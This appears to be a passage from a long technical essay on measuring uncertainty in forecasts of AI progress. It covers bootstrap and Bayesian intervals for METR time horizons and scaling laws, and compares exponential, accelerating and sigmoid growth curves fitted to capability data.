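A task gives the most information about a system's horizon when the system has an even chance of solving it. In the success curve that METR fits, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is 0.25 at even odds and 0.02 at 98%, so one attempt at even odds gives about as much information as thirteen at 98%. The critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* (2026) points out that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and that those tasks therefore provide almost no information about a horizon of many hours. A few failures on easy tasks can still distort the estimate by making the fitted curve shallower.

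The suite has few tasks at the long durations where information is needed. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR states that none takes more than 30 hours.

A simplified example shows why the upper end moves furthest. Suppose a system always solves three of those five tasks and never solves the other two. If we resample just these five, about 8% of the draws contain only solved tasks. The system then never fails on the longest tasks, so the resampled data don't show where its success rate drops to one half. The horizon has to be extrapolated from a gentle slope on shorter tasks, and it can land far beyond the longest task in the suite. Only 2.5% of estimates lie above the interval's upper end, so these 8% of draws would determine where that end falls. Only 1% of the draws contain no solved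 task, and even then the system's successes on many shorter tasks limit how far the estimate drops.

Real results near the horizon can be just as uneven. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that the system solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours and about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. Because its success rate rose with task length over that range, the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% depends heavily on which tasks a resample contains.

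Adding long tasks narrows the intervals. When METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate. But people had completed only 5 of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. The bootstrap treats every task length as exact, so its intervals leave out errors in those lengths. They also leave out uncertainty about which success curve to use. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

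The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower in relative terms than the one for Opus 4.6, even though the suite has fewer tasks near Mythos Preview's horizon. This doesn't mean METR measured the model better, because every resample draws from the same five longest tasks and can't contain a 60-hour task that the suite lacks.

### Shared errors in the level and the slope

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* also complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Sonnet is obviously more capable. A METR employee replied in the comments that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, so differences between systems are generally significant even when their intervals overlap.

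The reply is right about the statistics. The task sample shifts both horizons together, so checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a poor way to compare two systems. It is better to calculate the ratio of the horizons within each resample, using the same drawn tasks for both systems. If each horizon has a 95% interval of a factor of two either way, and the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the interval for the ratio is a factor of 1.6 either way, compared with 2.7 if the errors were independent. This interval is narrow enough to separate systems a generation apart, but too wide to rank two that differ by 20%. METR also advises against drawing conclusions from gaps that small.

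The same reasoning applies to a trend. The table uses eleven invented systems released six months apart, each with an interval of a factor of two either way. It compares fully independent errors with errors that have three quarters of their variance in common across all the systems. That share is an assumption, though Kwa and colleagues found that the systems they tested tended to solve the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

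| Standard error | Independent errors | Three quarters shared |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the middle of the data (doublings) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Slope (doublings a year) | 0.097 | 0.049 |

Sharing tasks across systems triples the error in the level and halves the error in the slope, because a common error moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. The slope becomes the larger source of uncertainty 1.6 years from the middle of the data if errors are independent, and about nine years from it if they are shared. A forecaster who resamples tasks separately for each system will therefore understate the uncertainty in the level and overstate it in the slope.

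However, some errors in the task sample affect only some systems. Short tasks determine the horizons of older systems and long tasks those of newer ones, so an error that affects only the long tasks changes the slope of the fitted trend. The METR note attributes this concern to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack timed human attempts. If METR has systematically misjudged their lengths, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

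When METR moved to a larger task suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days. The new estimate is only just inside the old interval, even though that interval was supposed to allow for an entirely new set of tasks and METR had kept most of the old ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap can't account for that difference because it resamples only the tasks in the old suite.

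### A trend with a wide interval

Some trends have an uncertain slope as well. A June 2026 study measured time horizons without reasoning, where the AI has to answer without first working through the problem in writing. It found a doubling time of 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. That is 0.98 doublings a year, with a range of 0.53 to 2.19. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 8-fold at the central rate, 3-fold at the slow end and 94-fold at the fast end.

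The interval includes the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found for ordinary time horizons, so the study alone can't establish that AI systems are improving more slowly without reasoning than with it, even though its central estimate is a much slower trend.

When the slope is this uncertain, it is safer to compute the bootstrap percentiles on the growth rate and then convert them to doubling times. A refit with almost no growth has a doubling time of many years, but one with a slight decline has a negative doubling time, which would be sorted with the fastest trends. Sorting by growth rate correctly places both refits at the slow end.

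## Bayesian fits: what the prior contributes to the spread

A bootstrap uses only the measured runs, while a Bayesian fit also uses a prior for the floor, coefficient and exponent. When the runs are few or noisy, the prior can determine most of the final interval's width, and readers can't tell this from the interval alone.

### From a prior to a forecast

Let θ stand for all the parameters of the loss law, L = E + A·C^(−α), together with the size of the noise. The prior, p(θ), gives each setting of θ a probability before the fit. The likelihood, p(data | θ), is the probability of the measured losses if θ were correct, so it is high for curves that pass close to the points. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior:

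p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) · p(data | θ)

Credible intervals for the exponent come straight from the posterior. Forecasting takes one more step, because each setting of θ predicts a different loss at the target compute, C*. The posterior predictive distribution averages these predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(L* | data) = ∫ p(L* | θ, C*) · p(θ | data) dθ

An analyst draws several thousand parameter settings from the posterior, calculates the loss at C* for each, and adds random noise to represent a single new run. Like bootstrap refits, these draws keep the correlations between the parameters.

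### How much weight the prior gets

If the prior and the estimate from the data are both normal, the posterior mean is the average of their means, each weighted by one over its squared standard deviation. Suppose a forecaster expects an exponent of 0.12 ± 0.03 and the runs give 0.15 ± 0.02. The weights are 1/0.03² = 1,111 and 1/0.02² = 2,500, so the prior has 31% of the total weight. The posterior mean is 0.141, with a standard deviation of 1/√3,611, or 0.017.

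If the runs give 0.15 ± 0.06 instead, the weight of the data falls to 278 and the prior has 80% of the total weight. The posterior is then 0.126 ± 0.027.

The table uses these exponents to extrapolate ten natural-log units beyond the centre of the data, to about 22,000 times the compute. The example treats the excess loss at the centre as known, and the excess loss at the target is that value multiplied by e^(−10α).

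| Basis of the forecast | Exponent | Excess loss remaining | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 30% | 17–54% |
| Precise data alone | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 22% | 15–33% |
| Precise data and prior | 0.141 ± 0.017 | 24% | 18–34% |
| Vague data alone | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 22% | 7–72% |
| Vague data and prior | 0.126 ± 0.027 | 28% | 17–48% |

With vague data, adding the prior narrows the range from a factor of ten to a factor of three, which is close to what the prior gives by itself. Moving the centre of the prior from 0.12 to 0.18 then changes the forecast from 28% to 18%. With precise data, the same move changes it only from 24% to 20%.

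The width of the posterior doesn't depend on whether the prior and the data agree. If the runs gave 0.25 ± 0.02, the posterior would be 0.21 ± 0.017, just as narrow as before, although 0.21 is three standard deviations from the prior and two from the data. A forecaster who sees such a conflict should look for its cause before combining the prior with the data. A prior with heavier tails, such as Student's t, would lose most of its influence here.

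### Choosing and checking priors for a loss law

A full fit has four steps:

1. Choose a prior for each parameter. The floor and the coefficient have to be positive, so forecasters often use log-normal distributions for them.
2. Draw a few hundred settings from the priors alone and plot the curves.
3. Fit the law, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that wanders through the parameter settings and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.
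4. Refit with other reasonable priors and compare the forecasts.

Plotting the curves can reveal that priors which look reasonable individually are unreasonable together. Suppose the coefficient is the excess loss at 1 FLOP and the exponent has a prior standard deviation of 0.03. At 10^19.5 FLOP, 45 log units away, the exponent alone spreads the curves over a factor of 14 in either direction. If the forecaster expects an excess loss of about 1 there, some curves will have an excess loss of 14, which is more than the total loss of 10.8 for a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens. Measuring compute relative to the centre of the data again fixes the problem.

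A flat prior also carries assumptions about the exponent. If it runs from 0 to 0.3, it gives a third of its probability to exponents below 0.1, which the forecaster may consider unlikely.

The prior on the floor needs the most care. In the seven-run example, giving it a standard deviation of 0.05 (where the excess loss at the centre is 1) cuts the standard error of α from 0.022 to 0.008, even with no prior on α. But if the prior on the floor is centred 0.1 too high, the fitted α rises by about 0.014, well over the standard error of 0.008.

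Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues used a Bayesian fit to plan a chemistry model with 1.8 billion parameters in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025). They fitted the two-input loss law to 138 runs of up to 603 million parameters, adding penalty terms for poorly chosen hyperparameters. Their priors were uniform from 0 to 2 for both exponents and log-normal for the floor and coefficients. The sampling took less than one CPU-hour. The table compares this fit with one that left out the penalties and gives 95% credible intervals in brackets.

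| Quantity | With penalties | Without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| α (model size) | 0.93 (0.77–1.09) | 0.84 (0.62–1.06) |
| β (data) | 0.54 (0.46–0.63) | 0.75 (0.54–0.96) |
| α/β | 1.75 (1.34–2.2) | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |
| Floor | 0.002 (0.00008–0.008) | 0.030 (0.010–0.044) |

The ratio α/β determines how fast the dataset should grow with the model. A model ten times larger needs 56 times as much data at a ratio of 1.75, but 14 times as much at 1.14. Changing the formula also multiplied the floor by 15, and the two intervals for the floor do not overlap.

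With penalties, the interval for the floor spans a factor of 100. The prior for the floor had a 95% range of about 0.0002 to 0.5, so the runs ruled out most of the high values. They barely constrained the low end, because the largest model in the sweep had a loss of about 0.03, where floors of 0.0001 and 0.001 give almost the same predicted losses. The lower end of the interval therefore comes mainly from the prior.

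### A network trained on synthetic curves

MCMC requires a formula for the prior, which is awkward when the curve might bend, flatten or rise for a while. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, avoid this requirement by using a prior they only need to sample from. They simulate a curve, add noise and cut it at some point. A neural network receives the points before the cut and assigns probabilities to possible values after it. Training increases the probability it assigns to the actual values.

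After training on 1.6 million such curves, the network has in effect learned how often each continuation follows a given beginning. Those frequencies are the posterior predictive distribution under the prior that generated the curves. Lee and colleagues show that their training objective minimises the average gap between the network's output and that distribution, so a large enough network with enough training should come close to it. Training took 2.6 hours on one processor, and each forecast takes a single pass through the network. The network outputs probabilities for future losses, not an exponent.

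The prior contains curves that fall smoothly, curves that fall with one to three changes of slope, and curves that fall, rise and fall again (double descent). Each falling stretch is either a shifted power law or a curve that starts flat and then becomes a power law. Lee and colleagues adjusted the distributions by eye until the curves resembled real ones.

The test compared the network with five formulas, MCMC versions of the same formulas, and an earlier network built for learning curves, using 324 real curves. The error in the table is a root-mean-square error in the logarithm, so 0.028 means an error of about 2.8%. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the share of outcomes an interval is supposed to contain and the share it actually contains.

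| Curves | Network's error | Best alternative | Network's calibration error | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image classification | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| 44 language | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| 192 from large language models | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.099 |
| 16 double descent | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.150 |

The network had the lowest error in all four groups and the best calibration in three, but its calibration is still poor. A squared error of 0.062 corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points. Points on the same curve tend to miss together, however, which would inflate the figure if Lee and colleagues calculated it curve by curve.

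The MCMC versions used different priors from the network, so the comparison cannot separate a better prior from a better method of inference. A further experiment does isolate the prior, because it retrains the same network on different synthetic curves:

| Shapes in the prior | Error on language curves | Error on double descent |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law only | 0.026 | 0.131 |
| Flat start, then power law only | 0.027 | 0.058 |
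| Both | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| Both, with changes of slope | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| Both, with changes of slope and rising stretches | 0.019 | 0.033 |

Allowing curves to rise cut the error on double descent by a third but made the language forecasts worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra possibilities interfere with the network's predictions because the language curves are so simple. On machine-translation curves, MCMC with the flat-start formula had an error of 0.014, compared with 0.025 for the network.

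When a curve was falling at the cut, Lee and colleagues never let its slope change afterwards, because they considered such breaks too hard to predict and expected them to make the intervals excessively wide. The network's intervals for a steadily falling loss therefore assume that the current trend continues, which matters a great deal for forecasts of AI progress.

### Learning from real training runs

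Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used real curves instead of the synthetic ones. They trained their network, NeuNeu, on 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts a model's accuracy for the rest of a run from its accuracy over the first 20%, plus the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens of validation text.

The model outputs five percentiles for each forecast. During training, an outcome above the predicted 90th percentile incurs nine times the penalty of one the same distance below it, so the average penalty is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the prediction. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should then contain 80% of outcomes.

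On runs that Hu and colleagues had kept out of training, the 80% interval contained 77.6% of outcomes, compared with 74.6% for a version of the model that saw only past accuracies. Both intervals were therefore slightly too narrow. Hu and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using past errors, to guarantee coverage.

NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss into accuracy, even though the logistic curves were given the true future loss. But these forecasts extend a run to at most five times the compute already used, so the good coverage may not hold for a new model with a thousand times the compute.

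NeuNeu, which Hu and colleagues describe as free of prior assumptions, has no explicit prior. But the collection of runs it was trained on has a similar effect, because the network predicts that new runs will behave like the old ones.

### Pooling model families

Other model families can also supply a prior. If the exponents fitted to many families averaged 0.12, and the true exponents varied by 0.03, then 0.12 ± 0.03 would be a reasonable prior for the next family. A hierarchical model estimates the average, the spread and each family's own exponent together. It pulls a family's estimate strongly towards the average when the family has few runs, and hardly at all when it has many.

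In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) pooled benchmark scores for 285 models from 170 families. The average family had fewer than two models, so most had too few to fit a separate curve. They give each family a starting level in four skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, and assume that these levels come from a shared normal distribution. Model size and training data raise the skills at the same rates in every family.

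The interval for an untested model comes from repeatedly drawing values for the shared parameters and the family's level, then simulating a benchmark score. These intervals allow for differences between families in level but not in slope. In a loss law, if families' exponents really had a spread of 0.03, ignoring it would leave out an error factor of 1.8 in either direction at a distance of ten log units.

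### Averaging over curve shapes

A forecaster who is unsure which formula is right can give each candidate a prior probability, update it according to how well the candidate predicts the data, and combine the forecasts using the updated probabilities as weights. Suppose two formulas are equally probable after the update and predict losses of 2.10 and 2.20, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The combined forecast is 2.15, with a standard deviation of 0.054. Most of that spread comes from the disagreement between the formulas, which the individual standard deviations don't include.

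The formulas' probabilities rarely stay equal. With 100 runs and independent errors, a formula whose typical residual is 5% larger than its rival's has odds of about 130 to 1 against it (1.05^100). The average then depends almost entirely on one formula because it fits slightly better inside the range, and fit inside the range is a poor guide to accuracy beyond it. Giving each formula a fixed weight, or reporting the forecasts separately, avoids this. The problem also affects trends over time, and researchers have refitted METR's time horizons with Bayesian methods.

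### Comparison with the bootstrap

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* that Bayesian and standard intervals are identical for a straight line with a flat prior. They train a modified recommendation model at 10% to 50% of full scale and extend a fitted power law to full scale. They count the change as beneficial if the probability of at least a 1% improvement in loss exceeds 90%. Their interval includes uncertainty in the fitted law but not the noise of the full-scale run.

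With a known floor and flat priors, a Bayesian fit to the seven pilot runs gives the exact ±9.0% band rather than the narrower bootstrap band, because the fit averages over the possible noise levels.

Bootstrap and Bayesian fits also differ when a parameter is close to a limit. If the true floor is near zero, many bootstrap refits will put it at exactly zero, whereas a Bayesian fit with a log-normal prior spreads the probability over small positive values. Only the Bayesian fit can use outside information about noise. Zhang and colleagues trained each configuration of their stock-order model once and got a bootstrap interval of 0.26 to 0.51 for α, which they say does not capture variation between repeated runs. A Bayesian fit could account for that variation with a noise prior based on repeated runs elsewhere.

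Like a bootstrap, a Bayesian fit can't cover a curve shape the forecaster left out, however wide the priors on its parameters, because every posterior draw follows one of the supplied formulas. Chen and colleagues found such a case when they added film genres to the training text of a language model with half a billion parameters. The text became about 30% longer, and the model's loss stopped following a power law. They suspect the model was too small to use the extra information.

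### Are priors arbitrary?

Fitting a single fixed formula is a stronger assumption than choosing a prior, even though priors make Bayesian fits look subjective. Two forecasters with the same runs and different priors will publish different intervals, but fixing the formula gives every other shape a probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about logistic curves, which assume that accuracy rises steadily and then levels off, although performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow.

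The chemistry fits support this reply. Changing the formula moved α/β from 1.75 to 1.14, while Wadell and colleagues got comparable results when they changed the prior on the noise. But the noise prior probably has little influence on the forecast, so changing the prior on the floor would have been a harder test.

The reply also works better for priors over many shapes than for a narrow prior on one exponent. A Bayesian fit of a single law assumes both the law and the prior. A forecaster can at least show the effect of the prior by publishing three ranges: one from the prior alone, one from the data with a flat prior, and one from the data with the chosen prior. In the example with vague data, these are 17–54%, 7–72% and 17–48%, so a reader can see that the measurements did little to narrow the forecast.

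## Choosing a growth curve for capability over time

A trend in time horizons is fitted to fewer data points than most loss laws, and no theory predicts its shape. METR's January 2026 estimate is based on 11 leading AI systems. Forecasters therefore have to choose a curve, and a few years past the data, that choice can change the forecast more than an error in the growth rate does.

### Slowing, steady and accelerating growth

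The generalized-growth model from epidemic forecasting carries over if the time horizon, h, replaces the number of cases:

dh/dt = r·h^p

Each doubling still takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p below 1, doublings get longer, but the horizon has no ceiling. With p above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio, and an endless series of such doublings takes only a finite time. If the next doubling takes T, the horizon becomes infinite after

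T/(1 − 2^(1−p))

The table assumes that the next doubling takes 130 days.

| p | Time for ten doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 years | never |
| 1 | 3.6 years | never |
| 1.05 | 3.1 years | 10.4 years |
| 1.1 | 2.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 1.2 | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |

An AI with an infinite horizon would succeed more than half the time on tasks of every length, but its abilities could still be finite. So a predicted date for an infinite horizon is not a good reason to rule out p above 1.

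However, that date is very hard to estimate. Three measurements determine the curve exactly: 2 seconds for GPT-2 (February 2019), 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The average doubling time fell from 222 days in the first interval to 148 in the second, which gives p = 1.09 and an infinite horizon in October 2030. But METR's 95% interval for GPT-4's horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. The low end gives p = 1.18 and a date of May 2027, while the high end gives p = 1.02 and a date in the late 2050s.

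### Four trends through the same data

A fuller analysis has the same problem. METR first estimates each system's horizon, then fits a line through the horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) combines both steps in one Bayesian model based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. The model jointly estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of successes and failures. In the model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, with a random amount added for each task because tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

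Moss then tried four growth curves for ability over time. A linear trend in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic trend accelerates, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating trend levels off.

All four growth curves fitted about equally well. Moss compared them by leaving out results and adding up the log-probabilities that the model gave those results. The totals differed by at most about 6 points. This is a weak test of the long-run trend because the omitted results come from systems already released, and the four curves give those systems nearly the same abilities.

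The forecasts were much further apart. The table gives the average date and 95% credible interval for reaching each of two horizons at 50% success. Moss takes the 125-year threshold from the forecasting group AI Futures' work on when AI could automate coding.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
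| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The average dates from the linear and quadratic trends are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. The two horizons are about 10.6 doublings apart. Over that span, the linear trend averages 4.4 months per doubling, close to its estimated doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), while the quadratic trend averages 2.4 months. For the 125-year horizon, the linear interval alone spans 28 months. A range that also covers the quadratic and power-law intervals spans 63 months, and it still doesn't account for a possible ceiling.

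Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so a published interval would mostly reflect the prior. The power-law fit appeared to rule out slower-than-exponential growth, but the saturating trend fitted the same data about as well. The data are therefore evidence against only one particular kind of slowdown.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that a linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older systems, the scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points, but the trend now had a visible kink around mid-2024 that no single smooth curve fit well.

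Most of the replies concerned a different claim, that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long. Moss distinguished a task of typical difficulty for its length from a randomly chosen task of that length. Very hard tasks pull down the average success rate, so the horizon for a random task is much shorter. Moss had assumed that METR measured the horizon for typical tasks. The METR researcher replied that METR fits its curves to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones, which makes its horizons closer to those for random tasks, and Moss accepted the correction. For the newest system discussed, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's were about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one.

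A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, which put the 80% horizons of recent systems at about twice METR's figures. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss's model treats every human time as exact. Some of those times are only estimates, and he had heard that perhaps 60% of the estimates fall within a factor of three of the measured time. The model would count errors that large as variation in difficulty.

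This dispute is about the level of the trend, so its outcome moves the dates by a limited amount. Switching from typical to random tasks delays both thresholds by 20 months under the linear trend. Under the quadratic trend the delay is 10 or 11 months, because doublings are shorter by the time the thresholds are reached.

Moss warns that treating human times as known exactly also makes all the intervals too narrow. ErnestScribbler later added that uncertainty to METR's method, which widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible error in the slope remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and true growth would be faster than estimated.

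### The case for a two-parameter exponential

METR originally argued for an exponential mainly because it fit better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In the generalized-growth model, a straight line has p = 0, an exponential has p = 1, and a simple hyperbola has p = 2. Rejecting the straight line and the hyperbola still leaves a wide range of p around 1, which includes the values from 1.02 to 1.18 given by the three-point calculation above.

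Another good reason to prefer two parameters is statistical. The table uses the same eleven invented systems, released six months apart, each with a horizon known to within a factor of two and with independent errors. It shows how uncertain the forecast trend is if the forecaster either fits a straight line to the log horizons or adds one term for curvature.

| Years after the last system | 95% range, straight line | 95% range, with curvature |
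|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.7 either way | factor of 2.9 either way |
| 2 | factor of 1.9 | factor of 6.0 |
| 3 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 15 |

The curvature term makes the error on the log scale grow with roughly the square of the extrapolation distance, and after three years the forecast gives very little information.

Leaving out the curvature term assumes that curvature is exactly zero, which METR's comparison can't support. A reasonable compromise is to keep the term and give it a prior centred on zero, with a spread the forecaster is willing to defend. The width of a three-year forecast will depend heavily on that spread, so readers need to know it.

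### The sigmoid with a turning point in 2025

The opposite view is that growth has already begun to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems:

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted curve's turning point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, is June 6, 2025. METR had said a sigmoid would put the turning point far in the future.

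Much of the disagreement comes from how the two fits measure error. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. The sizes of their errors imply that they worked in minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for every system. The table compares three hypothetical misses.

| System | Measured horizon | Prediction | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
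|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 100 times too long | 11 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 2 times too long | 29 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 10% too long | 299 | 0.02 |

When fitting error is measured in minutes, a 10% miss on the newest system counts ten times as much as predicting double GPT-4's actual horizon. The systems from 2024 and 2025 therefore determine almost the whole curve. Refitting a sigmoid this way to METR's published horizons for eight of these systems, with the turning point held at June 6, 2025, gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second. That miss would be very large on METR's logarithmic scale, but it is negligible in minutes.

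Whether to fit the time horizon in minutes or its logarithm should depend on how the measurement errors behave. On METR's original task suite, the 95% interval for the horizon was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. Each interval extends about a factor of two above and below the estimate, but GPT-5's is 27 times wider in minutes. Errors that grow in proportion to the horizon favour fitting the logarithm, because fitting minutes treats GPT-5's horizon as though METR had measured it to within the same number of minutes as GPT-4's.

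Later measurements also test the ceiling directly. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the turning point, and the same refit puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the larger suite was 5.3 hours, but its interval extended down to 2.8 hours, so that estimate alone was not enough to reject the ceiling. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours was entirely above the ceiling. METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart eleven days after the date on the sigmoid paper.

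Some horizons were also longer on the larger suite, GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. Raising the ceiling by the same ratio gives 5.4 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, released a few months later, started at 8.5 hours, well above the adjusted ceiling. The near ceiling is therefore wrong, although the intervals are too wide to tell how far above the curve these systems are.

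Ge and colleagues meant the curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to serve as a forecast itself. They accept that the data alone cannot rule out continued exponential growth. A distant ceiling also remains possible.

They also argue that a smooth exponential may depend on a new breakthrough arriving each time an old one runs out. They model capability as a product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering, each following its own sigmoid. When one levels off, the other can keep the total rising. In their fit, the inflection point was in November 2024 for the base model and in June 2026 for reasoning.

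They also prove that a product of equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first, then at a rate that falls as each technology passes its turning point, and finally levels off. Measured horizons instead grew faster after 2023. The fitted version can accommodate this because reasoning appears only in later systems, adding a new source of growth partway through. But a forecaster could likewise add a third technology whenever growth fails to slow, and past horizons don't show whether or when another will arrive.

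### From seven months to under four

The estimated doubling time has fallen by almost half since METR first published it. The original report said that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, although the commentary *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported this. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

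| Estimate | Systems counted from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 | 207 days (95% interval 166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026, original suite | 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026, larger suite | 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, larger suite | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026, newest suite | not stated | 3.6 months, about 110 days | 10-fold |

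The November figure, which comes from Faisal's account of the update by Kinniment and colleagues, is well outside the original interval. Over three years, the horizon grows by a factor of about 39 with a doubling time of 207 days, and about 1,000 with a doubling time of 110 days.

The estimate has not fallen steadily, since 110 days is longer than the 89 days measured from 2024. Both the tasks and the starting year change from row to row, so the table alone cannot show how much progress accelerated. Choosing the starting year also adds uncertainty that the published intervals omit. Someone who sees a bend in the chart at 2024 and starts the fit there has used the data to choose the model, and the interval should reflect that choice.

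Part of the bend may come from measuring capability by time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Leading systems crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons could have grown faster while their underlying ability grew at a constant pace. Moss saw little curvature in the relationship between task length and difficulty and kept it linear. If the flat range explained the whole bend, growth should have slowed again afterwards, but it has not slowed to the old rate. Horizons rose from o3's 2 hours in April 2025 to about a work week in November 2026, which is 4.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 4.4 months, although METR changed the tasks in between.

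Even if the bend is real, growth may have moved to a new constant rate, or it may be accelerating continuously. *METR Time Horizons* describes a third possibility, in which developers got a temporary boost by rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score). The paper predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of all compute and could no longer grow so fast.

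These explanations fit the past about equally well and lead to very different forecasts. Starting from a doubling time of 110 days:

| Assumption | Growth over three years |
|---|---|
| Slows to 207 days after one year | 115-fold |
| Stays at 110 days | 1,000-fold |
| Keeps accelerating, with p = 1.09 | 33,000-fold |

These rates describe mostly well-specified tasks that a computer can score. The November update also added longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

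Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the factor stayed at 33, milestones would arrive about a year and a half later, assuming a doubling time of 110 days. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap will widen, and forecasts of real work will need their own growth curve.

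### When the process itself changes

A bend in a chart does not show what caused it, so METR looked for a cause inside Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They estimated, as mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed.

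The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these estimates of how much faster the score has risen since October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
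| Range across other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

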